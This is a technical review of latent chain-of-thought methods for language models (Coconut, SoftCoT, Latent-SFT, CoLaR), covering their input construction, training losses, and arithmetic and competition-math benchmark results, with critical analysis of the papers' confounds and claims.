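With tied matrices at 3B, Coconut nearly matches written steps and beats Soft Thinking by almost 6 points. With separate matrices at 8B, it scores 20 points below written steps and almost 25 below Soft Thinking. Removing the training stage that introduces the mixture lowers LT-Tuning's score by 8.0 points at 3B and 23.5 at 8B. We would expect these results if hidden states made poor inputs in models with separate matrices. But the only model in the comparison with separate matrices is also the largest, so size could be responsible instead. Liu and colleagues also changed the batch size and learning rate between models.

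### Training can adapt the layers

Feeding raw hidden states back into a model that hasn't been trained to use them ruins its output. *Soft Thinking* (2025) reports that a model using Coconut's loop without training got no answers right and always ran to the maximum length. *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) reports that a Qwen model produced nonsensical text when run the same way.

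An unfamiliar distribution may not be the only cause, however. *Soft Thinking* also tried the plain average of the five most probable tokens' embeddings. The model solved only a few problems, even though that average lies within the region that mixtures of embeddings occupy. Averaging does shorten vectors, which CoLaR corrects by rescaling the sum. But the plain average also gives a token with a probability of 1% the same weight as one with 90%, so the input can misrepresent the model's prediction. *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that even probability-weighted mixtures degrade the text when they replace sampled tokens outright, and it introduces them gradually through a gate that at first relies mostly on the sampled token's embedding.

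Coconut trains the model, so the early layers can adapt to the vectors they receive, and the later layers can learn to produce vectors that the early layers already handle well. The later layers have some freedom to do this because Coconut's loss doesn't require a thought to predict any token. *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?* considers the mismatch more damaging in its setting, where every latent state must also yield a correct prediction through the output head. Even in Coconut the freedom is limited, since the same layers must still process the question and write the answer.

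GPT-2 learned to use raw hidden states as input despite the sixfold difference in length. On GSM8K, it scored well above the pause-token version when it fed them back, though a better-matched input might improve the score further. Larger models may adapt less because researchers often train them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Cui and colleagues, for example, trained all of GPT-2's weights but used LoRA for Llama.

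### What a clean test would hold fixed

Hao and colleagues tested reduced versions of Coconut, but none of them changes how a hidden state becomes an input. Later methods change this step, but usually change something else too. When Deng, Pang and colleagues replaced Latent-SFT's mixtures of token embeddings with raw hidden states, accuracy fell. But the mixtures also restrict what a latent token can contain, so removing that restriction may have contributed to the drop.

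A clean test would use one starting checkpoint, one training set, one curriculum, the same number of latent steps and the same set of trainable weights. Only the function that turns h into the next input would vary:

- h unchanged, as in Coconut
- h rescaled to the average length of a token embedding
- h shifted and transformed linearly so that its mean and covariance match those of the embeddings
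- a probability-weighted mixture of embeddings

The difference between the first two would measure the effect of length alone. The third would also correct the average position and spread, while keeping nearly all the information in h. If the mixture still did better than the third, the cause would have to be something other than mean and covariance, such as the mixture's restriction to known tokens. Each version would need its own learning rate, because rescaling an input also rescales the gradients that flow back through it.

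Running the test with the early layers frozen and again with them trainable would check the explanation. If the gap between the versions arises because those layers have adapted only to embeddings, training them should shrink it. Comparing two models of equal size, one with tied matrices and one without, would separate the effect of tying from the effect of size, which vary together in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

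### SoftCoT and the cost of fine-tuning

*SoftCoT* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does not depend on whether a model can adapt to its own hidden states, because it never feeds them back and never changes the main model. Xu, Guo and colleagues designed it after fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of models that already reasoned well. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 79.6% on GSM8K when only asked to work step by step, and 76.1% after they trained it with Coconut using LoRA.

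SoftCoT attributes the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data damages a model's existing abilities. GPT-2 had little reasoning ability to lose, so the problem would not have shown up in the original Coconut experiments. An instruction-tuned model has much more to lose, and training it on a few thousand problems may damage its reasoning more than it improves it.

Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on written solutions, with no latent steps, lowered the score to 75.7%, slightly below Coconut's, so the latent steps don't seem to have caused Coconut's drop. The test also doesn't establish forgetting in the usual sense, since the model got worse at the task it was training on. The score may also have fallen because the model switched from its own longer explanations to the terser style of the training solutions. Xu and colleagues present forgetting as a conjecture, and they ran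 each fine-tuned baseline only once.

### How SoftCoT works

The method uses two language models. In the main Llama experiments, the assistant is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the main model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both stay frozen.

1. The assistant receives an instruction, the question and N copies of a placeholder token. It processes them all in one pass.
2. The software takes the assistant's last-layer hidden states at the N placeholder positions. Each depends on the question, because attention lets the placeholders gather information from it.
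3. A trained linear layer, the projection, maps each of these vectors to the width of the main model's embeddings.
4. The main model receives its own instruction, the question and the N projected vectors, called soft thought tokens. It then writes out its reasoning and its answer in ordinary text.

If tᵢ is the assistant's hidden state at placeholder i, the soft token is

zᵢ = A tᵢ + c

For these two models, A has 4,096 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 8.4 million weights, roughly a thousandth of the main model's size. Training updates only A and c. The loss is the main model's error in predicting the written steps and the answer, and the gradient passes back through the frozen main model to the projection. Xu and colleagues trained a separate projection for each task that had training data, each for ten epochs on a single A100 GPU.

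SoftCoT never feeds the main model's hidden states back into its input. The assistant computes all N vectors in parallel, whereas Coconut needs a separate pass for each thought. SoftCoT is most similar to prompt tuning, which places trained vectors in front of a frozen model's input. Ordinary prompt tuning uses the same vectors for every question, but SoftCoT computes them from the question.

SoftCoT doesn't replace the written chain of thought, because the main model still writes out its steps. Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation, since they think the search for a solution takes place in the written text. The efficiency mentioned in their title comes mainly from training so few weights.

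SoftCoT also shows that inputs can be useful to layers trained only on token embeddings without being embeddings themselves. Its loss doesn't require a projected vector to have the length or direction of a token embedding, and the main model is frozen, so its early layers can't adapt to the vectors. The model can still use them because the projection is trained to produce vectors that improve the model's predictions. A learned projection could be applied to Coconut's loop too, but SoftCoT doesn't test that.

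### What SoftCoT gains

Xu and colleagues used five sets of questions. Besides GSM8K, they tested ASDiv-Aug, word problems in which they had replaced the numbers at random, and AQuA, multiple-choice algebra problems. The other two were StrategyQA, yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge, and Date Understanding. Date Understanding has no training data, so they reused projections trained on similar tasks. Each cell of the table gives accuracy in percent, first for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

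| Method | GSM8K | ASDiv-Aug | AQuA | StrategyQA | Date Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps, no training | 79.6 / 83.7 | 86.8 / 87.2 | 54.7 / 64.5 | 65.6 / 49.7 | 54.4 / 66.4 |
| Written steps with a text hint from the assistant | 80.8 / 84.9 | 87.0 / 88.6 | 55.8 / 65.0 | 66.6 / 52.7 | 58.2 / 67.0 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 75.7 / 81.8 | 86.7 / 86.8 | 52.4 / 62.6 | – | – |
| Coconut | 76.1 / 82.5 | 86.8 / 86.9 | 53.2 / 63.4 | – | – |
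| SoftCoT | 81.0 / 85.8 | 87.2 / 88.9 | 56.3 / 72.4 | 69.0 / 60.6 | 59.0 / 67.5 |

SoftCoT has the highest score in every column, but many of the margins are small. Averaged over the five sets, it beats untrained written reasoning by 2.3 points for Llama and 4.8 for Qwen. It beats the text hint, which also uses the assistant but involves no training, by 0.9 and 3.4 points. With Llama, its lead over the text hint is 0.3 points on GSM8K, which is less than the variation between runs, and two questions out of 250 on Date Understanding.

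AQuA and StrategyQA account for about four fifths of Qwen's average gain over untrained reasoning. On StrategyQA, Qwen started at 49.7%, no better than guessing between yes and no. SoftCoT trained on 1,832 examples of the task, so part of its 11-point gain may come from learning what kind of answer the questions call for. Xu and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a prompt-tuning baseline, in which the trained vectors stay the same for every question. Such a baseline would show how much the assistant's hidden states contribute beyond this effect.

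Changing the assistant's size made almost no difference. With Qwen2.5 assistants of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, GSM8K accuracy was 85.76%, 85.81% and 85.84%. This fits better with the soft tokens carrying a simple cue about the kind of problem, or with most of the benefit coming from the trained projection, than with the tokens carrying a partial solution. A model 14 times as large should produce better partial solutions.

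The number of soft tokens matters little as well. Xu and colleagues tried 1 to 32 on ASDiv-Aug with Llama. Accuracy peaked at six, and every setting beat plain written reasoning. Text hints needed about 24 tokens for similar accuracy, and very short ones lowered it. Xu and colleagues conclude that one soft token can replace about four text tokens, but all these scores are within roughly a point and a half of one another. Their main experiments used four soft tokens.

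Newer and stronger models also show both small and larger gains. Qwen3-8B's scores rose from 91.9% to 92.5% on GSM8K, from 70.0% to 75.0% on AQuA and from 80.3% to 85.6% on Date Understanding. Coconut training instead lowered its GSM8K score to 88.0%.

SoftCoT did much worse in Liu and colleagues' comparison, where the models were first trained on written GSM8K solutions. It scored 33.2% against 29.9% for written steps at 1B, but 43.7% against 50.5% at 3B and 46.1% against 61.7% at 8B. Training the models first removes much of SoftCoT's purpose, which is to leave a capable model unchanged. Still, the result shows that a projection can produce vectors that hurt a frozen model, and that freezing the weights protects the model's abilities only when the soft tokens are absent or harmless.

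SoftCoT can be combined with self-consistency, in which a model writes several solutions and the most common answer is chosen. With ten solutions per question, Llama's GSM8K score rises to 90.4% without soft tokens and 90.6% with them. In SoftCoT, all ten solutions start from the same soft tokens, because the assistant's pass involves no random choice. The same group's follow-up, SoftCoT++ (2025), varies the soft tokens. It gives the assistant several sets of initial tokens, each of which yields different soft tokens for the same question, and adds a contrastive loss that pushes these soft tokens apart. The main model then writes a solution from each set of soft tokens.

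## Latent-SFT: latent tokens as mixtures of vocabulary embeddings

Latent-SFT deals with the embedding mismatch by making every latent token an average of token embeddings, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. Soft Thinking feeds back the same kind of average, but Latent-SFT also trains the model to produce and use these averages. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Latent Reasoning in LLMs as a Vocabulary-Space Superposition*. Their 2026 revision, *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, adds random noise to the training.

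### Mixtures and the convex hull

If h is the hidden state, the latent token z is

α = softmax(W·h / T)

z = E·α = Σᵥ αᵥ e(v)

Here α holds one weight for each token in the vocabulary, and each column of E is a token embedding. T is a temperature, and values above 1 make the weights more even. Softmax makes every weight positive and makes them add up to 1.

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, with embeddings of two numbers each: "3" at (4, 0), "7" at (0, 4) and "=" at (−2, −2). If the model gives them scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, softmax turns these into weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

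z = 0.6·(4, 0) + 0.3·(0, 4) + 0.1·(−2, −2) = (2.2, 1.0)

The three embeddings are the corners of a triangle, and z lies inside it because the weights are positive and add up to 1. A point outside the triangle, such as (4, 4), would need a negative weight (0.75, 0.75 and −0.5). A weight of 1 on a single token would put z at that token's corner, which is the input the model gets when it writes the token. With a full vocabulary, the triangle becomes a region with many corners in thousands of dimensions, called the convex hull of the embeddings.

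The hull also limits length, so no mixture can be longer than the longest embedding, and most are shorter. In the example, z has length 2.4, while the embeddings have lengths 4, 4 and 2.8. So, unlike Coconut's thoughts in GPT-2, a latent token can't be six times as long as a typical embedding.

### Effective rank

Deng, Pang and colleagues justify this choice partly by the shape of the embedding matrix. A matrix has a set of singular values, which measure how far it extends in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … by their sum gives proportions p₁, p₂, …, and the effective rank is the exponential of their entropy:

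erank(E) = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same formula, which comes from a 2007 paper by Roy and Vetterli, to a model's internal vectors. As *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) explains, the formula gives 1 if the matrix has only one direction and the full rank if all the singular values are equal. Deng, Pang and colleagues found that in several language models the singular values of the embedding matrix fall off quickly and its effective rank is far below the maximum. They conclude that the space of meanings is low-dimensional and that latent tokens should stay inside it, because a model would otherwise struggle to learn meaningful vectors.

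But a matrix with a low effective rank can still span the whole space. For example, a matrix with singular values 8, 1 and 1 has an effective rank of only 1.9, but its columns span all three dimensions. Llama-3.2-1B's matrix has about 128,000 embeddings in 2,048 dimensions, so it almost certainly spans the whole space too. The 2025 paper's formal definition of a latent token allows any real numbers as weights, so it would admit every vector, including raw hidden states, if the softmax didn't restrict the weights.

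The fall in singular values may also have a more ordinary cause in word frequency. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives that, under its assumptions, the spread of the embeddings along successive directions falls at the same rate as the probability of successively rarer tokens. The low effective rank would then partly reflect the fact that some words are much more common than others.

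### Making the latent tokens

A model that hasn't been trained on mixtures makes little use of them. *The Illusion of Superposition?* found that off-the-shelf models process a mixture almost exactly as they process a single token, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Latent-SFT therefore trains the model in two stages, first to use mixtures and then to produce them.

The training data contain written chains but no latent tokens, so the first stage creates them. It uses two copies of the same language model, an encoder that receives the written chain and a decoder that receives only parts of it. The software cuts the chain into segments S₁, …, S_N, either at natural breaks or after every r tokens, where r is the compression factor, and inserts a special token after each segment. If each number and sign in the spoons problem counts as one token, a factor of 2 gives five segments: "21 /", "7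 =", "3 5", "* 3" and "= 15".

An attention mask called the induction mask lets each special token attend to the written reasoning before it but not to the other special tokens. The third one, for example, can attend to all the text from "21" to "5", but not to the vectors at the first two special tokens. The encoder's hidden state at each special token then passes through the output head and the softmax, and the resulting weights give the latent token zᵢ.

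The decoder has to continue the solution from there. Under a second mask, the supervision mask, it receives the question and the latent tokens z₁ to zᵢ, and predicts everything from segment i + 1 to the answer. The mask hides the earlier written segments and the later latent tokens. The loss averages the decoder's errors over all the starting points:

L_sup = (1/N) Σᵢ (average of −log p(x | question, z₁, …, zᵢ) over every token x from Sᵢ₊₁ to the answer)

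After the third latent token in the spoons problem, the decoder must write "* 3 = 15" and then the answer. It cannot see the text "21 / 7 = 3", so it has to get the 3 from the latent tokens or recompute it from the question. In Latent-SFT, each latent token has to support a specified continuation, whereas Coconut's loss does not require a thought to stand in for any particular piece of text.

The masks make it hard to train the encoder and decoder together from the start, so Deng, Pang and colleagues first train the encoder with the decoder frozen, then the decoder with the encoder frozen, and finally both together. On eight A100 GPUs, the three phases take 12.5 hours for the 1B Llama model and 39 hours for a 7B model.

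### Training the model to produce them

The encoder can't help when the model answers a new question, because there is no written chain for it to read. The second stage discards it and trains the language model to generate the latent tokens itself. The input is now the question, the latent tokens from the first stage and the answer. At each latent position, the model's next-token distribution q should match the encoder's weights α, and at each written position it should predict the correct token y:

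L = λ · (average of KL(α‖q) over latent positions) + β · (average of −log q(y) over written positions)

The KL divergence, KL(α‖q) = Σᵥ αᵥ log(αᵥ / qᵥ), is zero when the model's predicted distribution q equals the target α. If α puts all its weight on one token, the divergence reduces to −log q for that token, which is the ordinary loss for written text. Learning to produce a mixture is therefore close to what the model did in pretraining. Methods that train a model to reproduce a hidden state have no such target distribution, and usually minimise the distance between two vectors.

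These targets spread their weight over several tokens, so a well-trained model's predictions should be spread out too. *A*-Thought-V2* (2026), a later paper that uses similar targets, reports higher entropy at latent positions than at written ones and attributes it mainly to the targets. So a spread-out prediction at a latent step is weak evidence that the model is weighing alternatives.

Because the latent tokens already exist, the second stage also avoids the slow sequential passes of Coconut's training. The drawback is that the model takes the encoder's latent tokens as input during training but its own when it answers a question. A mistake in one of its own tokens then affects all the later ones.

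The revised version replaces the fixed target α with a noisy one:

α̃ = softmax((log α + g) / τ)

Each token's entry in g is a separate random draw from the Gumbel distribution. Adding this noise and then taking the highest-scoring token is equivalent to sampling a token from α. Softmax instead gives a mixture, and the token with the most weight can change from draw to draw. For example, with τ = 1, the value used in the experiments, draws of 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3 change weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.34, 0.62 and 0.03.

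Deng, Pang and colleagues prove that, on average, the noise adds a penalty on the curvature of the loss, which favours solutions that still work when the mixture changes slightly. The proof assumes small perturbations, but with τ = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 1.28, enough to multiply or divide a token's weight by 3.6 before the weights are rescaled. The theorem is therefore at best a rough guide to the experiments. The second stage takes another 12 hours for the 1B model and 50 for the 7B model.

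### Results on arithmetic

With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the revised version scores 52.4% on GSM8K, compared with 49.4% for written reasoning and 41.1% when raw hidden states replace the mixtures. The table gives accuracy in percent for the first version, which had no noise. SVAMP and MultiArith are also sets of arithmetic word problems. The first four columns of scores use a compression factor of 2, and the last uses 4.

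| Version | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | MultiArith | GSM8K, factor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 49.4 | 11.9 | 59.8 | 93.2 | – |
| Latent-SFT | 50.4 | 10.9 | 57.8 | 93.8 | 44.6 |
| With raw hidden states | 41.1 | 9.0 | 49.6 | 91.1 | 36.7 |
| Without the induction mask | 41.3 | 9.3 | 53.6 | 91.5 | 38.8 |
| Without the supervision mask | 49.0 | 10.3 | 56.5 | 93.0 | 42.6 |

At factor 2, Latent-SFT takes 12.4 latent steps per GSM8K question, compared with 25.6 written tokens. Its average accuracy over the four sets is 0.4 points below that of written reasoning. Doubling the factor roughly halves the number of steps and lowers GSM8K accuracy by 5.8 points.

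Noise appears to add about 2 points on GSM8K, which is the difference between the two versions. The raw-hidden-state score is the same in both, which suggests that those runs never used noise. If so, the fairer comparison is 50.4% against 41.1%, a gap of 9.3 points instead of 11.3. The written baseline had no noise either, though a penalty of this kind might have helped it too.

The induction mask matters almost as much as the mixtures. Without it, special tokens can attend to one another, and Deng, Pang and colleagues suggest that the later ones then pick up unreliable information from the earlier ones before training stabilizes. They also call the drop from removing the supervision mask substantial, but on GSM8K it is only 1.4 points at factor 2 and 2.0 at factor 4. Without the supervision mask, the latent tokens only have to support the final answer, but the encoder still reads the written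 chain, which may be enough to give them useful content.

Building latent tokens from vocabulary embeddings doesn't make them readable. In one GSM8K problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner uses three, then another four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The written solution is 16-3-4=9, then 9*2=18. The most probable tokens at Latent-SFT's latent steps form "47 <<000=>>9218 <<18", and the model correctly answers 18. The digits 9218 might correspond to the 9, 2 and 18 of the second calculation, but nothing in the first calculation matches 47 or 000.

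The 3-point lead over written reasoning is fragile. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of questions alone. The written baseline is also low. *MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) cites 61.6% from the CODI paper for the same model trained on written steps from the same data. Latent-SFT would be 9 points behind that baseline.

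Much the same group later repeated the comparison in *Latent-GRPO* (2026), using the same base model and training data for both methods. Latent-SFT scored slightly lower, at 47.6% against 49.5%. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, report identical Latent-SFT accuracies on all four sets, so their figures are probably not an independent replication. They added a gate that chooses between written reasoning and compression as the model reasons. The gate raised the average over the four sets from 50.5% to 53.1% without lengthening the reasoning, which suggests that Latent-SFT's constant compression factor partly limits its accuracy.

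### Harder problems and the baseline

For competition mathematics, Deng, Pang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, which already writes long chains of thought, on 57,544 solutions with chains shorter than 4,000 tokens. MATH-500 is 500 problems selected from MATH, and AIME24 is the 30 problems of a 2024 competition for strong high-school students. The first three rows of the table are from the revised version of the paper, which limited every model to about 4,000 tokens per answer. The last row is the written baseline from the first version.

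| Version | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent-SFT | 79.8 | 19.2 |
| Written steps, fine-tuned, limited length | 73.8 | 17.7 |
| Latent-SFT with raw hidden states | 67.8 | 7.8 |
| Written steps, full length | 92.6 | 54.4 |

Within the limit, Latent-SFT beats written reasoning by 6 points on MATH-500. Its 1.5-point lead on AIME24 is smaller than the paper's 1.6-point margin of error for that score. The written solutions on AIME24 averaged 4,016 tokens, so the limit must have cut most of them off, many before they reached an answer.

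At full length, written reasoning averaged 3,616 tokens on MATH-500 and 12,992 on AIME24, with scores close to those DeepSeek published for the released model. Latent-SFT scores 12.8 points lower than these scores on MATH-500 and 35.2 lower on AIME24, though it takes only about 760 and 1,480 steps. The revised paper claims that Latent-SFT shortens reasoning by a factor of up to 5.5, but someone who already has the 7B model would give up this accuracy to get the shorter reasoning.

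Deng, Pang and colleagues attribute the drop on AIME24 to errors that build up over long latent chains and to the short training examples. A model trained only on chains under 4,000 tokens has had little chance to learn to solve problems that normally take it three times as many. The fine-tuned written baseline had the same limitation, so comparing the two results can't separate the effect of latent reasoning from that of the training data.

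*Latent-GRPO* repeats the test with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model without DeepSeek's training on long chains, and lets the written solutions run longer. Latent-SFT scores 64.9% on MATH-500 and 6.7% on AIME24, while fine-tuning on written solutions scores 67.4% and 13.4%. The latent chains are 2.5 times shorter on MATH-500 and almost four times shorter on AIME24. When the written baseline has enough tokens to finish its solutions, Latent-SFT uses far fewer steps but is less accurate, most clearly on the hardest problems.

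### What the convex hull rules out

The hull excludes long vectors and any vector that requires a negative weight. A latent token can give "3" a large weight, but it can't subtract the embedding of "7" to mark 7 as wrong. It can only give "7" a weight near zero.

Restricting z to the hull need not lose any information about the hidden state h. In a model with tied matrices, such as Llama-3.2-1B, and with T = 1, z is the gradient of log Σᵥ exp(e(v)·h) with respect to h. This function is strictly convex unless all the embeddings lie in a single hyperplane. The gradient of a strictly convex function never takes the same value at two different points, so in exact arithmetic different hidden states always produce different mixtures.

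In practice, however, arithmetic has limited precision. If one token has a weight of 0.999, all the others together contribute about a thousandth of z, and a common 16-bit number format keeps only two or three significant digits, so whatever else the hidden state contained is practically lost. Latent-SFT also allows keeping only the most probable tokens to save computation, which discards still more. In LT-Tuning, Liu and colleagues blend the hidden state back into the mixture because the hidden state holds context that the token probabilities may leave out.

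Mixing can also lose word order. An evenly weighted mixture of "5", "-" and "3" is the same for 5-3 and 3-5. Suleymanzade and colleagues avoid this by giving each position in a segment 0.9 times the weight of the one before. In 5-3, the weights of "5", "-" and "3" are then 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, and in 3-5 the weights of "5" and "3" are swapped. They prove that this scheme preserves order exactly, and at 32-bit precision it does so for all the segments in their experiments, which have up to 11 tokens. In their tests on GSM8K, it scored 57.2%, compared with 54.2% for even weights. Latent-SFT's weights come from a trained encoder, which could learn a similar scheme, but the loss doesn't require it to.

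The hull also contains many points that are useless as reasoning steps. It includes every average of two good latent tokens, and *Latent-GRPO* points out that such an average may not lead to any correct solution. The egg problem can start with 16-3=13 or with 3+4=7, but a vector halfway between these steps may support neither. This becomes a problem in reinforcement learning when several correct solutions to the same question adjust the same first latent token in different directions. *Latent-GRPO* therefore lets only the most probable correct solution adjust that token.

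With this and two other changes, reinforcement learning raised Latent-SFT from 47.6% to 66.3% on GSM8K and from 64.9% to 80.4% on MATH-500. Written reasoning reached 62.3% and 75.2% with the same kind of training. On AIME24, the latent version reached 26.6% and the written version 16.6%. Supervised training had evidently left Latent-SFT well below the accuracy that mixtures can reach, so the restriction to the hull can't be the main reason for its earlier deficit.

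The input to each latent step may not need to be in the hull. The method in *MUX* trains the token probabilities at each latent step to match a mixture, as Latent-SFT does, but it feeds the raw hidden state back as the next input. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and six latent steps, it scores 56.7% on GSM8K. In one test, accuracy rose from 32.7% with no such targets to 48.2% with targets at all six latent steps. A large part of Latent-SFT's advantage over Coconut may therefore come from giving each latent step a target in the vocabulary.

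That is hard to reconcile with the 9 points Latent-SFT loses when raw hidden states replace its mixtures. The loss may arise because the model in those runs was trained to match hidden states from a separate encoder, which is harder than matching a set of token probabilities. A version of Latent-SFT that kept its vocabulary targets but fed back the model's own hidden states would test this.

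## CoLaR: predicting compressed embeddings

CoLaR (Compressed Latent Reasoning) also builds its latent tokens from token embeddings, but without an encoder. It adds up the embeddings of several consecutive reasoning tokens and trains the model to predict the resulting vector. In *Think Silently, Think Fast*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) also wanted to let users choose the compression factor when they ask a question. They wanted some randomness in the latent steps so that reinforcement learning could compare different chains for the same question.

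### Adding embeddings without changing their scale

If c consecutive reasoning tokens have embeddings e₁, …, e_c, their compressed embedding is

z = (e₁ + … + e_c) / √c

The obvious alternative is the average, which divides by c. To see the difference, treat each number in an embedding as a random draw with mean 0 and variance σ². When draws are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, and dividing a draw by k divides its variance by k². For two tokens a and b,

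Var((a + b) / 2) = (σ² + σ²) / 4 = σ²/2

Var((a + b) / √2) = (σ² + σ²) / 2 = σ²

Averaging c token embeddings reduces the variance from σ² to σ²/c, while dividing their sum by √c keeps it at σ². This scaled sum also multiplies the mean by √c, so the mean has to be zero to stay unchanged. Tan and colleagues found that it is close to zero in most pretrained models. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, σ is about 0.02, so an embedding of 2,048 numbers typically has a length of about 0.9. A scaled sum of five embeddings has the same typical length, but their average has a length of about 0.4.

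The derivation also assumes that the embeddings are uncorrelated. If every pair had correlation ρ, the scaled sum would have variance σ²(1 + (c − 1)ρ). For example, five copies of one token would give a vector √5 times as long as that token's embedding. Since the weights add up to √c rather than 1, a scaled sum can lie outside the convex hull that contains all of Latent-SFT's mixtures. Like an evenly weighted mixture, it is the same whatever the order of the tokens.

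The scale of the compressed embeddings matters in CoLaR because a single model trains on every compression factor c from 1 to 5. If the embeddings were averaged, the model's inputs and targets would shrink as c rose. When Tan and colleagues used averages, GSM8K accuracy fell from 40.1% to 36.9% at c = 2 and from 26.8% to 20.6% at c = 5.

Yerram, He and Choi (2026), in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, found no difference between the two divisors in their own method, C-MTP. The results are compatible because each C-MTP model has one compression factor, which keeps the scale of its inputs constant with either divisor. C-MTP also predicts tokens instead of vectors, so its loss doesn't depend on the scale of a target vector.

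### The two training objectives

At each training step, the software draws c at random, cuts the written chain into groups of c tokens and replaces each group with its compressed embedding. The GSM8K chains enclose every equation in double angle brackets. If each number, sign and bracket pair counts as one token, the spoons chain has 14 tokens and splits like this:

| c | Groups |
|---|---|
| 2 | "<< 21", "/ 7", "= 3", ">> <<", "5 *", "3 =", "15 >>" |
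| 5 | "<< 21 / 7 =", "3 >> << 5 *", "3 = 15 >>" |

These vectors all come from the written chain, so the model can process the question, the compressed chain and the answer in a single pass. But as in Latent-SFT's second stage, mistakes can accumulate once the model relies on its own predictions.

The first objective uses the ordinary output head, which Tan and colleagues call the language head. At each latent position it learns to predict one token, drawn at random from the next group, and after the chain it learns to predict the answer. If t₁, t₂ and so on are the drawn tokens followed by the answer tokens, the loss is

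L_comp = −(1/(L_c + L_a)) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | question, compressed embeddings and answer tokens before i)

where L_c is the number of groups and L_a the length of the answer. Over many draws, each token in a group is the correct label equally often, so if the chain is certain, the loss is lowest when each has probability 1/c. Before the group "/ 7", the model should give "/" and "7" a probability of 0.5 each. The language head also predicts when the reasoning ends.

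The second objective trains a latent head, a three-layer network that takes the hidden state and outputs two vectors of d numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. When the model answers a question, the next latent token is

ẑ = μ + σ ⊙ ε

where ε contains independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. To keep training stable, Tan and colleagues divide the target embeddings by their overall standard deviation, the 0.02 mentioned above, and multiply the predictions by it before feeding them back.

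### The two losses for the latent head

Tan and colleagues tried two losses for this head. One is the negative log-likelihood of the target under the predicted Gaussian. For a single number z, the standard formula is

−log p(z) = (z − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ + ½ log 2π

*Think Silently, Think Fast* prints the first term of the loss with 2σ in the denominator instead of 2σ², and its project page has the same formula. Both also leave out the constant at the end, which is harmless, but the missing square changes which σ minimizes the loss. For an error of size r, the standard loss is lowest when σ = r, but the printed one is lowest when σ = r²/2, so an error of 0.5 would lead to a spread of 0.125 instead of 0.5. Treating σ as a variance doesn't fix the formula, because the logarithm would then need a factor of ½. The missing square is probably a misprint, since the sampling rule treats σ as a standard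 deviation.

Models trained with the likelihood loss fitted simple arithmetic poorly, so Tan and colleagues introduced a second loss, which they call soft-MSE:

L_soft = E[(μ + σε − z)²] − α · ½ log(2πeσ²)

The first term is the expected squared error of a sampled latent token. The second is the entropy of the Gaussian, and α, a positive constant, sets how strongly the loss rewards a wide spread. The expected squared error equals (μ − z)² + σ², so apart from a constant the loss is

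L_soft = (μ − z)² + σ² − α log σ

Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives σ² = α/2. The best spread is therefore the same at every step, however uncertain the model is, whereas under the likelihood loss it follows the typical size of the error. In effect, soft-MSE trains the mean with ordinary squared error and adds a constant level of noise.

Xie and colleagues describe the model behind the 40.1% score as deterministic, which doesn't match Tan and colleagues' account of soft-MSE. The two descriptions would agree in practice if α were small enough to make the noise negligible.

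Both losses work poorly when the chain could continue in more than one way, as in the egg problem. A Gaussian has a single peak, so the best μ is the average of the possible targets. If two targets are equally likely, equally long and perpendicular, their average is only 0.71 times as long as either. Dividing by √c doesn't prevent this shrinkage, because it only preserves the length of the targets themselves. The likelihood loss makes up the missing length with noise, which points in a random direction instead of towards one of the targets.

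Predicting tokens avoids some of this difficulty, because a model can assign high probability to several different tokens at once. C-MTP trains the model to predict all the tokens in the next group, then samples a group of tokens and averages their embeddings to make each latent token. Yerram and colleagues compared it with CoLaR, using the official CoLaR code and the same Llama model. At a compression factor of 2, C-MTP scored 62.1% on SVAMP and 12.6% on GSM-Hard, compared with 52.5% and 8.9% for CoLaR. C-MTP converged in about 5 epochs, while CoLaR took about 50. Yerram and colleagues also trained C-MTP to match the internal vectors of a model that reads the written chain, but found that it works without this extra training.

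### Results on arithmetic

With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, CoLaR scores 40.1% on GSM8K at c = 2 and 26.8% at c = 5, compared with 49.4% for written reasoning. It averages 12.7 and 5.6 latent steps, respectively, while written chains average 25.6 tokens. Both CoLaR scores come from the same trained model. The table compares CoLaR's scores, in percent, with those of four altered versions. The averages cover GSM8K, GSM-Hard, SVAMP and MultiArith, on which written reasoning averages 53.6%.

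| Version | GSM8K, c = 2 | Average, c = 2 | GSM8K, c = 5 | Average, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLaR with soft-MSE | 40.1 | 48.8 | 26.8 | 41.7 |
| Deterministic latent head | 39.7 | 48.2 | 26.7 | 41.3 |
| No reasoning tokens in the language loss | 39.1 | 48.2 | 24.8 | 40.1 |
| Average instead of scaled sum | 36.9 | 46.6 | 20.6 | 38.3 |
| Likelihood loss | 32.3 | 44.8 | 20.3 | 37.6 |

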